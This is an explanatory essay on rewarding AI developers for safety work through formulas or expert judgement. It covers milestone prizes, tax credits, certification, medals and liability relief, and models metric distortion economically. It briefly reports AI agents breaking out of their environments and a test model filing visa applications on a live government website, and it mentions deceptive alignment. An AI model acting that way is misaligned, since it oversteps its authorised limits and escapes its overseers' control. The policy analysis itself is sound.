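# Rewarding AI developers for safety: formulas or expert judgement

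## What a safety reward consists of, and two ways to decide it

A performance reward is a benefit that a public authority gives a firm for doing better than a set level. The benefit may be money, tax relief, preference in government purchasing or less exposure to lawsuits. Energy and water regulators have used such rewards for decades, as have government departments in contracts with private firms. More recently, economists and lawyers have proposed them for AI developers, the companies that train large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The aim is to get these companies to do more and better safety work, which is any work that lowers the chance that a model does serious harm through misuse or malfunction. For example, developers test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use them and study why they behave as they do.

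An authority that offers such a reward needs a way to decide who gets how much. It can write a formula in advance and use it to calculate each reward from measurements, or it can ask experts to review the work afterwards and judge how much it deserves.

### The five pieces

Either way, the scheme has the same five parts: the conduct the authority wants to encourage, the evidence of whether that conduct took place, a judgement that turns the evidence into a score, a rule that converts the score into an amount, and the payment itself. The judgement may be simple arithmetic or a long committee discussion.

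An award fee in a US government contract is a good example. Its rules are in FAR's *Subpart 16.4* (2026), part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing. The conduct it rewards is good performance on cost, schedule and technical quality. For evidence, the agency writes a plan for measuring performance against each criterion. An Award-Fee Board evaluates the work, which receives one of five ratings. A table converts the rating into a share of a pool of money: 91 to 100 per cent for "Excellent", 76 to 90 for "Very Good", 51 to 75 for "Good", at most 50 for "Satisfactory" and nothing for "Unsatisfactory". The plan sets the size of the pool, and a contractor that fails to earn part of it in one period cannot earn that part in the next.

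It helps to consider the parts of a safety reward separately because one can fail while the others are sound. Suppose an authority wants chatbots to give fewer dangerous answers and accepts each developer's own test report as proof. The goal is sensible, but the evidence is weak, and a wiser panel or a better conversion rule won't fix that.

Every scheme also needs a baseline, the level a firm must exceed to earn any reward. The authority pays for what firms would have done anyway if the baseline is too low, and firms ignore the offer if it is out of reach. Where a federal contract contains a formula, the FAR allows a higher fee only for results that surpass the target, cuts the fee for results that fall short, and keeps targets distinct from the contract's minimum requirements. Award fees are looser, since a contractor that only meets its requirements can still collect up to half the pool.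 Instead of a single threshold, the guide to incentive regulation in Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Third Approach*, a reference work on utility regulation, recommends a menu in which the firm chooses its own goal, earns more for a harder one, and keeps only a minimal return if it picks the easiest.

### From a formula to a free hand

A safety reward is a formula reward if an outsider with the same data could calculate the payment, and a discretionary reward if the outsider would have to guess what the assessors will think of the data. "Data" here means the records of the firm's work and excludes the assessors' marks, because otherwise every committee that finishes with a points table would count as using a formula. A reward based on many numbers can still be discretionary, since a panel may read hundreds of test results and have full discretion over how much each one counts.

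FAR provides for both kinds. Its "predetermined, formula-type incentives" suit work with measurable targets, such as the range of a missile or the thrust of an engine. Award fees are for work where nobody can set useful objective targets beforehand, and the decision on them is "solely at the discretion of the Government". The table gives an invented example for each step on the scale between the two.

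| Step | Invented example | Can an outsider calculate the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure formula | A developer receives $1 million for each percentage point by which its model's rate of harmful answers on a fixed test falls below 5 per cent. | Yes |
| Formula with adjustment | The same, except that the regulator may cut the sum by up to a fifth if it thinks the developer trained the model on the test questions. | To within a fifth |
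| Panel scoring against published criteria | Five experts mark each developer out of 100 under published headings, and every point above 60 earns $100,000. | Only after the panel has given its marks |
| Committee with a free hand | Each year a committee divides $20 million among the developers that, in its view, did most for safety. | No |

The federal award fee is close to the third step but leaves somewhat more discretion, because each rating sets only a range for the payment. On a pool of $10 million, a rating of "Very Good" is worth between $7.6 million and $9 million.

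Lawyers have long argued over where legal duties should fall on a similar scale, from specific rules to broad principles. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies that argument to the most advanced AI systems. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date, while principles adapt better. The right degree of precision can vary between requirements and over time. The paper is about obligations rather than rewards, but an authority handing out money faces much the same trade-off.

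### Why pay for safety at all

Governments have cheaper instruments than rewards. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024), in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, sort the possible responses to unsafe AI into banning, taxing and rewarding. They count liability as a kind of tax, because a firm that must compensate victims pays more when its product is less safe. They read the European Union's AI Act as mostly banning and taxing.

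All three instruments address the same problem, which is that a developer keeps much of the profit from a more capable model but bears only part of the harm when safety fails. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the example of sexual images made with an AI system without the consent of the person shown, who suffers the psychological and social harm. They add that firms have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer that holds back a model for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

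The market already pays for some safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the loss. Competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The developer gains from a safer model only through the access fee it negotiates, which may not cover the full value of the improvement, so it may spend too little. Tsoy's analysis covers only everyday errors. Market pressure is probably even weaker for catastrophic risks, since the people harmed may not be anyone's customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also sees market incentives falling furthest short for catastrophic risks, though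 Trout works for an AI insurance company and has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The argument so far supports making developers pay for harm, which a fine could do. The case for rewards rests on the limits of fines and minimum standards. Under negligence law, a firm owes compensation only if it took less care than a court thinks reasonable. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that under liability proposals of this sort a developer that "met or exceeded" the standard would face no liability. A developer that far exceeds the standard therefore spends more than one that barely meets it, though neither owes anything. Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, would give developers a reason to exceed the minimum, but only if courts can trace the harm to the firm and the firm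 has the money to pay. The authority could also raise the minimum. In Tsoy's model this increases spending on safety, but a strict enough standard cuts profits, which may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

Safety research presents a further difficulty because when one developer finds a better way to make models safe, its rivals can often copy the method without sharing the cost. Trout lists these spillovers, along with the large upfront cost, among the reasons the industry does too little of this research. Liability alone will not correct this, because a firm's legal costs do not fall when its discovery prevents an accident at a competitor.

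De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, offer a general theory of when rewards work better than penalties. Penalties have the advantage that a threat that works never has to be carried out, whereas a reward must be paid every time it works. They find rewards superior when the lawmaker does not know what to expect of people and so cannot specify the duty, or when the law requires much more of some people than of others and penalties would impoverish those who must do more. Both situations fit AI safety research fairly well. Legislators cannot specify the discovery a developer ought to make next year, and a fine for failing to make it would fall on the few companies able to try.

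Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, starts from the difficulty of specifying what a safety law should require. AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt, a known device that a law could simply require, and rewards might help produce the knowledge needed to write later laws. To the objection that these companies are already rich, Arbel answers that the problem is how they allocate their money, and a reward is meant to influence their future decisions. OpenAI publicly promised a safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, but by Arbel's account the team got 1 or 2 per cent.

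Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, concludes that rewards are less useful than punishment in regulation. Rewards succeed in markets because most markets are open to competition, so a firm does best by competing. A regulator mostly has no competitors, and firms that face one are more likely to game the rules or look for someone who can fix the result. Braithwaite was writing about regulation in general, but his objection has some force for an industry in which a handful of large companies would deal with a single body paying the rewards.

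### Why safety work is hard to count

It is easy to reward a bus company for punctuality because its buses arrive late or on time every day. Rewarding AI safety is harder because much of the work concerns events that have not happened. A year without a catastrophe may be due to good precautions, luck, or models that were not yet capable of causing one, and the record doesn't show which. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical threshold of reliability, but according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

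The methods are also still being invented. Schuett and colleagues found some agreement on which lines of safety research are promising but little on which matter most, so an authority could not rely on settled opinion to weight them in a formula. Even what counts as safety research is unclear. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, dealt with better ways to train models on human feedback. That technique began as a safety measure, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and so easier to sell. A reward for each safety paper would have paid for a good deal of research that the companies already had commercial reasons to do. It would have missed work that they kept unpublished, sometimes with good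 reason, because publishing it would help attackers.

Another problem is information asymmetry, which means that one side of a transaction knows things the other needs and cannot easily find out. A developer knows what data went into its model, what problems turned up during training and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders know only what the developer discloses and what they can discover by testing the model themselves. This weakens both kinds of reward, because a formula that uses the developer's own figures depends on its disclosures as much as a panel that reads its report does. Experts can at least ask for missing information, if the scheme entitles them to an answer.

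### Gaming, discretion and legitimacy

The debate between formulas and expert judgement is mostly about three issues. The first is gaming, which means raising the score without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. Rehse and colleagues imagine a safety measure that checks whether a model avoids certain keywords. Developers could train their models to avoid those words and leave the harmful content in place. Supporters of panels claim that an expert would notice this and refuse to pay. Supporters of formulas reply that firms can also influence a panel, with polished reports and friendly contacts, and that a weakness in a published formula is at least visible to everyone and can be fixed. Arbel doubts that developers would bother with elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies, given what they already spend on making models more capable and the damage exposure would do to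 their reputations. That may be true of elaborate schemes, but training a model to avoid a list of words costs little.

Discretion is the assessors' freedom to decide what the work is worth once they have seen it. Its defenders point out that assessors can credit unforeseen advances and allow for circumstances. FAR justifies award fees partly by the flexibility they give to consider the conditions in which a contractor worked. Critics answer that discretion also allows leniency, favouritism and inconsistency, and that a developer has less reason to pay for an improvement if it cannot tell beforehand what the improvement will earn.

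Legitimacy depends on whether the firms that lose, and the taxpayers who fund the winners, have good reason to accept the result. Supporters of a formula argue that it treats every firm alike and that anyone can check the calculation. Supporters of a panel argue that qualified people examine the actual work and can explain their decision. Both methods rely on human judgement. In the first example in the table, someone had to choose the test, the 5 per cent and the $1 million before seeing any of the work. Supporters of panels consider this a defect of the formula, while its defenders consider it a safeguard because whoever chose those figures did not yet know which company would be paid.

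## The rewards proposed or offered to AI developers

In December 2024, Rehse, Valet and Walter of ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, proposed an EU programme that comes close to the pure formula in the table above. Other proposals leave more decisions to tax officials, certifiers or award panels.

### Payment for reaching a milestone first

In the scheme that Rehse and colleagues describe, the EU would publish a series of safety milestones and attach a fixed sum to each. A milestone might be a certain level of accuracy when users ask for facts. The first developer whose model reaches a milestone would receive the whole sum, and the others could still compete for the next one, which would be harder and pay more. Firms, universities and other institutions could enter, though the EU might restrict entry to institutions based in Europe or require entrants to release their models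 openly so that others could use the safety technique.

The milestones would also have to cover ordinary performance, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe. To measure performance, the proposal suggests public contests such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of competing models without knowing which model wrote each one. To measure safety, it relies on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave and validators check whether they succeeded.

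Most of the judgement comes before a milestone is set. A board of experts would advise on the milestones, the measures and the sums. It would have to consider whether false statements matter more than harmful instructions, and how much usefulness a developer may give up for safety. Once a milestone is set, an outsider could calculate the payment, although a validator still has to decide during the test whether a doubtful answer counts as misbehaviour.

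The EU also needs to know how large a reward would persuade developers to compete. They have a rough idea themselves, but if someone simply asks them, they have every reason to name a high figure. Rehse and colleagues suggest a survey method called choice-matching, which ties what a respondent receives to the answers of others who responded in a similar way. It has four steps:

1. The EU announces that it intends to commit significant funding.
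2. Developers that want to compete register, and only registered developers can win the next milestone.
3. The organisers survey a random selection of them. Each developer states the smallest reward for which it would try to be first, and the most it would pay for some other useful good, such as the specialised chips (GPUs) that run AI models. It then has to buy chips at the price named by a respondent whose minimum reward was similar to its own.
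4. The organisers look at the spread of minimum rewards and choose a figure.

The chips are meant to make it expensive for developers to exaggerate how much money they need. Suppose developer A needs €50 million and values a chip at €30,000, while developer B has costlier plans, needs €100 million and values a chip at €40,000. If A also claims to need €100 million, the organisers match it with B, and A must pay €40,000 a chip, €10,000 more than it values each one. On an order of 500 chips, A would lose €5 million by exaggerating.

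That may not be enough to deter A. If the false claim raises the reward by €20 million and A has an even chance of winning, the lie is worth €10 million to A on average, twice what it costs. If A may decline the chips, the lie costs nothing, so the purchase should ideally be compulsory. Rehse and colleagues treat understatement as exaggeration in reverse, but the price of the chips doesn't seem to deter it. By claiming to need only €50 million, B would get its chips for just €30,000, so only its interest in a larger reward would discourage it from understating.

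Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers might misunderstand their proposed mechanism or collude to push the rewards up. Collusion looks like the bigger worry, since they count fewer than a handful of companies competing internationally in generative AI.

Even if developers answer honestly, their answers don't settle how large the reward should be. If five developers name €40 million, €60 million, €90 million, €150 million and €400 million, a reward of €90 million attracts three of them and €150 million attracts four. Someone has to decide whether a fourth competitor is worth another €60 million. Rehse and colleagues say that this cutoff "requires judgement" and will also depend on the budget, and they would err on the high side.

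The precedents for such rewards are encouraging up to a point. Funders once guaranteed a fixed price for a working vaccine against pneumococcal disease, and DARPA, the US military research agency, ran a Grand Challenge that led to breakthroughs in driverless vehicles. In both cases it was fairly clear what would count as success. The EU would first have to find equally clear milestones for AI safety.

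### Tax credits for safety research

Unlike a milestone programme, which pays for results, a tax credit pays for spending. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give developers a credit of 25 per cent on qualifying research. The eight qualifying areas include protection against attacks, data privacy, fairness, alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values) and "human-AI collaboration". To claim the credit, a developer must spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with redactions where security requires them, and maintain a public policy on managing risks. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit and could consult other agencies on definitions. It would expire after ten years.

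In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of an imaginary developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Its credit is $10 million, a quarter of that $40 million, so the percentage applies to all the qualifying spending, and last year's figure only determines whether the firm may claim. One way Haykel applies the credit is to exempt $10 million of the firm's income from tax. At the US federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, this saves the firm $2.1 million, whereas an ordinary tax credit would take the full $10 million off its tax bill.

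The next table assumes an ordinary credit and a hypothetical developer that spent $30 million on safety research last year. The third column follows Haykel's method, and the last shows an alternative that pays only on the increase in spending.

| What the developer does this year | Spending it claims | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends the same as last year | $30m | $0 | $0 |
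| Spends $100,000 more | $30.1m | $7.525m | $25,000 |
| Spends $10m more | $40m | $10m | $2.5m |
| Spends the same, and relabels $20m of product work as safety | $50m | $12.5m | $5m |
| Spends $10m more, and relabels $20m | $60m | $15m | $7.5m |

Under Haykel's method, the first $100,000 of extra research spending earns a firm more than $7.5 million in credit. Each further dollar earns only 25 cents and raises the level the firm must beat next year. A developer interested mainly in the credit would therefore increase its spending only slightly each year. Paying only on the increase removes the large initial payment, but a firm can then cut its research one year, restore it the next and collect for the same increase again.

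In the fourth row, the developer does no more safety research than before. It has moved $20 million of work on making its chatbot follow instructions better from the product budget to the safety budget and called it alignment. This isn't necessarily dishonest, because training on human feedback, the largest category in the survey by Delaney and colleagues, makes a chatbot both safer and easier to sell. Relabelled spending counts towards next year's hurdle, so the developer would need to relabel a little more each year. A company whose product budget is many times its safety budget could keep doing that for a long time.

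Haykel expects the publication requirement to help outsiders judge whether the credit pays for meaningful research. Publication would expose unsupported claims, but a good paper on getting models to follow instructions would probably pass. Tax officials would have to decide how much of a dual-purpose project counts as safety before they could apply the 25 per cent rate.

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. Their law review article proposes a credit for safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and reclaiming tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety projects. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed a 2025 draft, reports that qualifying costs would include staff training in secure design, alignment research and tests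 against malicious attacks. The draft recommended starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refining them later, arguing that waiting for perfect measures would favour work on capabilities. It also acknowledged that tax authorities may lack the expertise to assess such claims.

Arbel writes that the most serious objection to these subsidies is the difficulty of telling safety work from capability work, and that the article's attestation and audit mechanisms address it. Attestation generally means someone vouches for a claim, and an audit means someone checks it. With both, however good the rules are, whether spending earns the credit depends on a person's judgement.

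To take back the credit after a failure, officials must decide whether the failure was serious enough and whether the developer was responsible. The credit would then depend partly on results, which is better than paying for spending alone. However, a developer that has already claimed the credit might have a reason to keep quiet about its failures.

### Rewards that come through the buyer

A government can also reward a developer by steering customers to it. In an April 2026 essay, Arbel suggests a small tax reduction for businesses and individuals who subscribe to AI services that hold a safety certificate. Customers of a certified service might, for example, get a 10 per cent credit on every token, the small unit of text by which providers bill. The developer would receive no money from the government, but it could charge more than an uncertified rival and still cost the customer less.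 The reward would reach foreign developers too. When the US offered tax advantages for energy-efficient products, Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers redesigned their products to qualify.

Deciding whether to award the certificate is much harder than calculating 10 per cent of a bill. An inspector can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, but Arbel's list for AI includes resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. He accepts that a comprehensive set of criteria may not exist yet, and would begin with common-sense requirements and revise them once or twice a year. Like a minimum standard, the certificate would also give a developer no reason to do more than pass.

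Arbel proposes an AI Safety Charter, under which firms that show leadership on safety would get priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research. He does not name a body to decide which firms qualify. The charter's value would depend on how much a firm sells to the government, so a developer could hardly calculate what a given safety improvement would earn. Simpler compliance is also a questionable reward for safety, because a firm with a good record would get less scrutiny even though its next model may have abilities that none of its earlier models had.

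Arbel also proposes a way to address rivals copying safety discoveries for free. A lab could patent its method but would have to license it to everyone at modest royalties on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" terms. The lab would earn more as others used the method more widely, which comes closer to paying for results than a research credit does. Someone would still have to decide what royalty is reasonable.

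### Honours, prizes and bounties

Prestige is the cheapest of Arbel's rewards. A Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal would go to perhaps three organisations a year at a White House ceremony, and recipients would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. An attestation body would also run a public leaderboard recording who solved recognised safety problems first. Researchers already compete for citations and benchmark rankings, and Arbel thinks a reputation for safety would help companies recruit them.

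Arbel's model is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, created in 1987, which carries no cash prize. An analysis commissioned by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, estimated the award's benefits at roughly 820 times its costs, mostly from improvements that firms made while trying to win it. He also cites a US workplace safety regulator's programme that lets sites fly a flag if they meet its standards. Injury rates at these sites are about half the average for their industries, but this is limited evidence that the programme improves safety, because the safest workplaces are the most likely to apply.

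Arbel claims that firms can game a tax credit but cannot reliably fabricate prestige, because no lab can keep faking the technical achievement needed to top a leaderboard or win its peers' recognition. This is fairly convincing for peers, who know the field and can change their minds, but less so for leaderboards, because companies can train their models to raise the published scores. Arbel himself notes that many safety benchmarks track a model's general capability. The developer with the most capable model would tend to top a leaderboard built on those benchmarks.

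The medal's worth would depend on who chooses the winners and who presents it. A presidential medal for AI safety, for example, would have been worth less to researchers in September 2026, when the US president responded to warnings about AI's dangers by telling a technology summit that the whole thing was a hoax, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* (2026).

Organisers can award prizes by formula or by expert judgement. ZEW's milestones are prizes whose winning condition is public from the start, while whoever awards the medal chooses the winner. Leaving the choice to the awarder suits discoveries that nobody could have described in advance. A prize does little for safety unless its organisers aim it at safety. Rehse and colleagues report that the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge was not aimed at safety and funded no start-up that said it intended to make fundamental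 progress in that area.

A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each instance of something, usually a flaw. AI developers normally pay bounties to outsiders who find a way around their models' safeguards. A public authority could use bounties to pay the testers in a milestone programme, where Rehse and colleagues consider it particularly important to align everyone's incentives. If it offered €1,000 for each confirmed harmful answer, testers might submit hundreds of small variations on one flaw, and a panel would have to decide which were the same and how serious each was.

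### Protection from legal liability

Under Dean Ball's framework for private governance, discussed earlier under negligence law, developers could opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims, meaning lawsuits for compensation, over customers' misuse of their models. The scheme rewards compliance with the private body's standards, and that body decides who complies. The government would spend no money on the reward, but people harmed by the misuse would bear a cost because they could no longer recover damages from the developer.

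This protection is worth most to the developer with the most to fear from lawsuits, which may be the one whose models are easiest to misuse. A careful developer with little risk of being sued gains less from the same certificate.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected liability exemptions for AI companies before a House committee in September 2026. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* quotes him saying "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make the creators liable for what they build. He was responding to what he said the companies wanted, not to Ball's plan. OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms caused by AI, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain kinds of safety conversations.

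Under Ball's plan, developers must earn the protection, and it covers only misuse by customers, so a defender can argue that it is far from the "blank check" Bessent warned against. Liability is also a weak incentive where nobody can trace the harm. But Bessent's objection is still relevant, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for every danger, including those the certifier never thought of, and protection weakens that reason.

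### What governments had offered by December 2026

In November 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force in Bessent's own administration, took up a narrower kind of relief. President Trump had set it up after a series of security breaches by AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. In October, the task force had said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

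At its meeting on 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage reporting, but published accounts differ on who would get legal relief. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes options for letting providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences. It treats reporting standards for AI developers as a separate item. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, similarly reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences could not withstand AI. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, in *US Recommendation to AI Companies on Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents* (its headline in translation), relays a Bloomberg account in which an unnamed official says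 the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious incidents.

The first two accounts fit better with the task force's words, quoted by Geller, about organisations that had reasonable protections only a short time ago. If those accounts are right, the relief goes to the victims of attacks and does not reward AI developers. If the Bloomberg account is right, developers benefit for being open about incidents, not for avoiding them, so a developer with ten incidents could claim relief ten times.

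A reward for openness could still be useful. Hoefer describes how a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, and how Anthropic itself reported this to the government. But CNA reports that AI companies often revealed breakouts by their agents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Relief limited to prompt reports would therefore reward something that developers do not yet do reliably.

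Leading AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The reported terms include no payment, tax relief or purchasing preference for a company that meets them. Rehse and colleagues found in late 2024 that existing EU programmes supported computing power, data and the adoption of AI, but none focused on making generative AI safer.

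### Objections to paying for safety

One objection to all these schemes is that companies should make their products safe without being rewarded for it. A high enough baseline would answer this objection, but the right baseline changes over time. In August 2026, a government might sensibly have rewarded AI companies for hiring an external auditor. By December, the signatories of the accord had promised to hire one without a reward.

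Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the baseline would update automatically, since each developer has to exceed its own safety spending from the year before. This favours firms that have neglected safety. A developer that raises its spending from $1 million to $2 million gets a credit of $500,000 under Haykel's method, while one that has spent $100 million every year for a decade gets nothing. A common baseline would avoid this, but the authority would have to decide how much safety research is normal for companies of very different sizes.

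Another objection is that the rewards are too small to matter. The $10 million in Haykel's example is 1 per cent of the developer's income before tax, and the tax it saves may be less. Arbel replies that a reward only has to influence the next decision, drawing on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of new drugs won approval in the following decades.

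The argument works when a decision is close. A 25 per cent credit would reduce the developer's cost for a $10 million safety team to $7.5 million, which could persuade an undecided research director, but not if the alternative is a capability project that the company expects to repay its cost many times over. The imbalance in investment that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel describe suggests that many of these decisions are not close. Narotzki notes in the 2025 draft that the comparison with drugs is also limited because a medicine has to reach a clear regulatory endpoint, whereas measures of AI safety are still developing.

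Safety teams may lack time more than money. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports its case with reports that OpenAI rushed the safety evaluations of its model GPT-4o in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors. Cheaper research would not have given the evaluators more time. A reward that addressed this problem would have to make it worthwhile to delay a launch, and how much a developer loses by delaying depends largely on what competitors do in the meantime.

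Part of the case for rewards is political. In April 2026, Arbel saw little support in Washington for mandates, while a tax credit did not require any senator to argue for restricting American companies. He also expects rewards to help future regulators, because practices that spread through incentives can become the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases. But IBTimes UK notes that Democrats are due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, which could increase pressure for tougher oversight.

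Arbel sees little risk in trying rewards first because he thinks they "foreclose nothing". That is largely true of a medal or a tax credit that expires after ten years. Liability relief is harder to undo, because people harmed while it is in force may never recover their losses, even if a legislature later repeals it.

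## How a formula steers effort, and how firms have gamed formulas

A milestone prize pays a developer according to a test score, and a research tax credit pays according to a line in the company's accounts. Only some of the developer's safety work raises that number. Economists study this problem with models in which one party pays another whose effort it cannot observe. The best-known model with several kinds of work is in Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and teach only what is on the test.

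### A model with two kinds of work

Suppose a developer can do two kinds of safety work. A test picks up the first, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer does an amount a₁ of it. The test misses the second, such as research into why the model behaves as it does, and the developer does an amount a₂ of that. The value of all this work to the public is

V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

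where f₁ and f₂ are what a unit of each kind is worth. The authority cannot observe V. It sees only a score,

P = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + noise

where g₁ and g₂ are the points that a unit of each kind adds, and the noise is luck that averages out to zero. The authority pays s + bP, a fixed sum plus an amount b for every point. The work costs the developer ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each further unit costs more than the one before.

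The developer adds work of each kind until the next unit costs as much as it earns. The next unit of measured work costs a₁ and earns bg₁, so the developer chooses a₁ = bg₁ and, by the same reasoning, a₂ = bg₂. Neither choice depends on f₁ or f₂, even if the developer is honest, because it is not paid for V.

The authority can still choose b well. The surplus is the value of the work minus its cost, which comes to b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²). It is largest when

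b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

or (f·g)/(g·g) in the shorthand for vectors. If the authority could pay for V directly, the developer would choose a₁ = f₁ and a₂ = f₂, and the surplus would be ½(f₁² + f₂²). The best formula reaches this fraction of it:

(f·g)² / [(f·f)(g·g)]

This is the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows from the same point. A score whose arrow points the same way as the true value reaches 100 per cent, and one at right angles to it reaches zero. The arrow's length makes no difference, because an authority that counts ten points where it used to count one can pay a tenth as much for each.

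If the unmeasured work is instead worth three times as much as the measured work, then f = (1, 3) and the authority's surplus can be at most 5. The table shows how much of that surplus the authority gets from the best formula for each of four scores.

| What adds to the score | Best payment per point | Value of the work | Cost of the work | Share of the attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of work, in proportion to their worth: g = (1, 3) | 1 | 10 | 5 | 100% |
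| Both kinds equally: g = (1, 1) | 2 | 8 | 4 | 80% |
| Only the measured work: g = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| The measured work, plus a trick that adds 2 points a unit and is worth nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2% |

The 80 per cent in the second row is encouraging, since a score can have the weights quite wrong and still work well if it measures everything that matters. A score that leaves out the more valuable work does much worse. The trick in the last row might be training the model on the test questions. The authority has to cut its payment from 1 a point to a fifth of that, because most of the points come from the trick. If it kept paying 1 a point, the developer would spend 2.5 to produce work worth 1.

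Paying too much does harm even when the developer doesn't game the formula. With the score in the third row and a payment of 3 per point, the developer does three units of measured work, which together are worth 3 but cost 4.5. A legislature that doubles or triples the reward after disappointing results could therefore make things worse.

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion, which the angle captures, and its risk, which comes from noise. A firm that dislikes uncertain income must be paid extra to accept it. If r is the strength of that dislike and σ² is the variance of the noise, the best payment per point falls to (f·g)/(g·g + rσ²). In the third row, with rσ² equal to 1, the authority would pay half as much per point and reach 5 per cent of the surplus instead of 10. Risk probably matters less for the largest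 AI developers, which can absorb an unlucky result on a reward of $10 million, but distortion affects rich and poor firms equally.

### When the two kinds of work need the same people

In this model a poor formula still does some good, because the authority gets ten per cent of the surplus and would get nothing without a reward. The model assumes that the developer does no safety work unless someone pays for it, and that the formula takes no effort away from unmeasured work. Neither assumption fits AI developers well. They do some safety work for commercial reasons, and their researchers can work on only one project at a time.

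Holmstrom and Milgrom drop both assumptions. Without a reward, a developer with ten safety engineers might assign five to measured work and five to unmeasured work, roughly as the public would want. At the values used above, their work is worth 5 + 15 = 20. If the authority then offers a reward for the measured work, the developer might move all ten engineers to it. The score, which is all the authority sees, would double from 5 to 10, while the value of the work would fall from 20 to 10.

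The displacement is usually only partial. Suppose each extra unit of measured work takes k units away from unmeasured work. If we ignore risk, the best payment under Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula is f₁ − kf₂, which is 1 − 3k in the example. The authority should then pay 1 a point when k is zero, 0.4 when k is a fifth, and nothing when k is a third. When k is more than a third, the best payment is negative, which in practice means no reward.

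The same result explains why people renovating their homes rarely offer the builder a bonus for finishing on time. They can easily check the date but not the builder's attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without such care, the best contract of this type is a fixed price with no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. The proof assumes that the builder will take some care without a bonus. A fixed price would be useless with a builder who does nothing unless paid for it.

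The argument for weak rewards therefore depends on how much good work the developer already does and how easily the reward draws people away from it. If the developer can use the money to hire ten more engineers, k may be close to zero. It may even be negative, since better tools for testing a model could also help the researchers who study it, and in that case the authority should pay more. But if experienced safety researchers are scarce, the developer will increase measured work mainly by moving them off unmeasured work.

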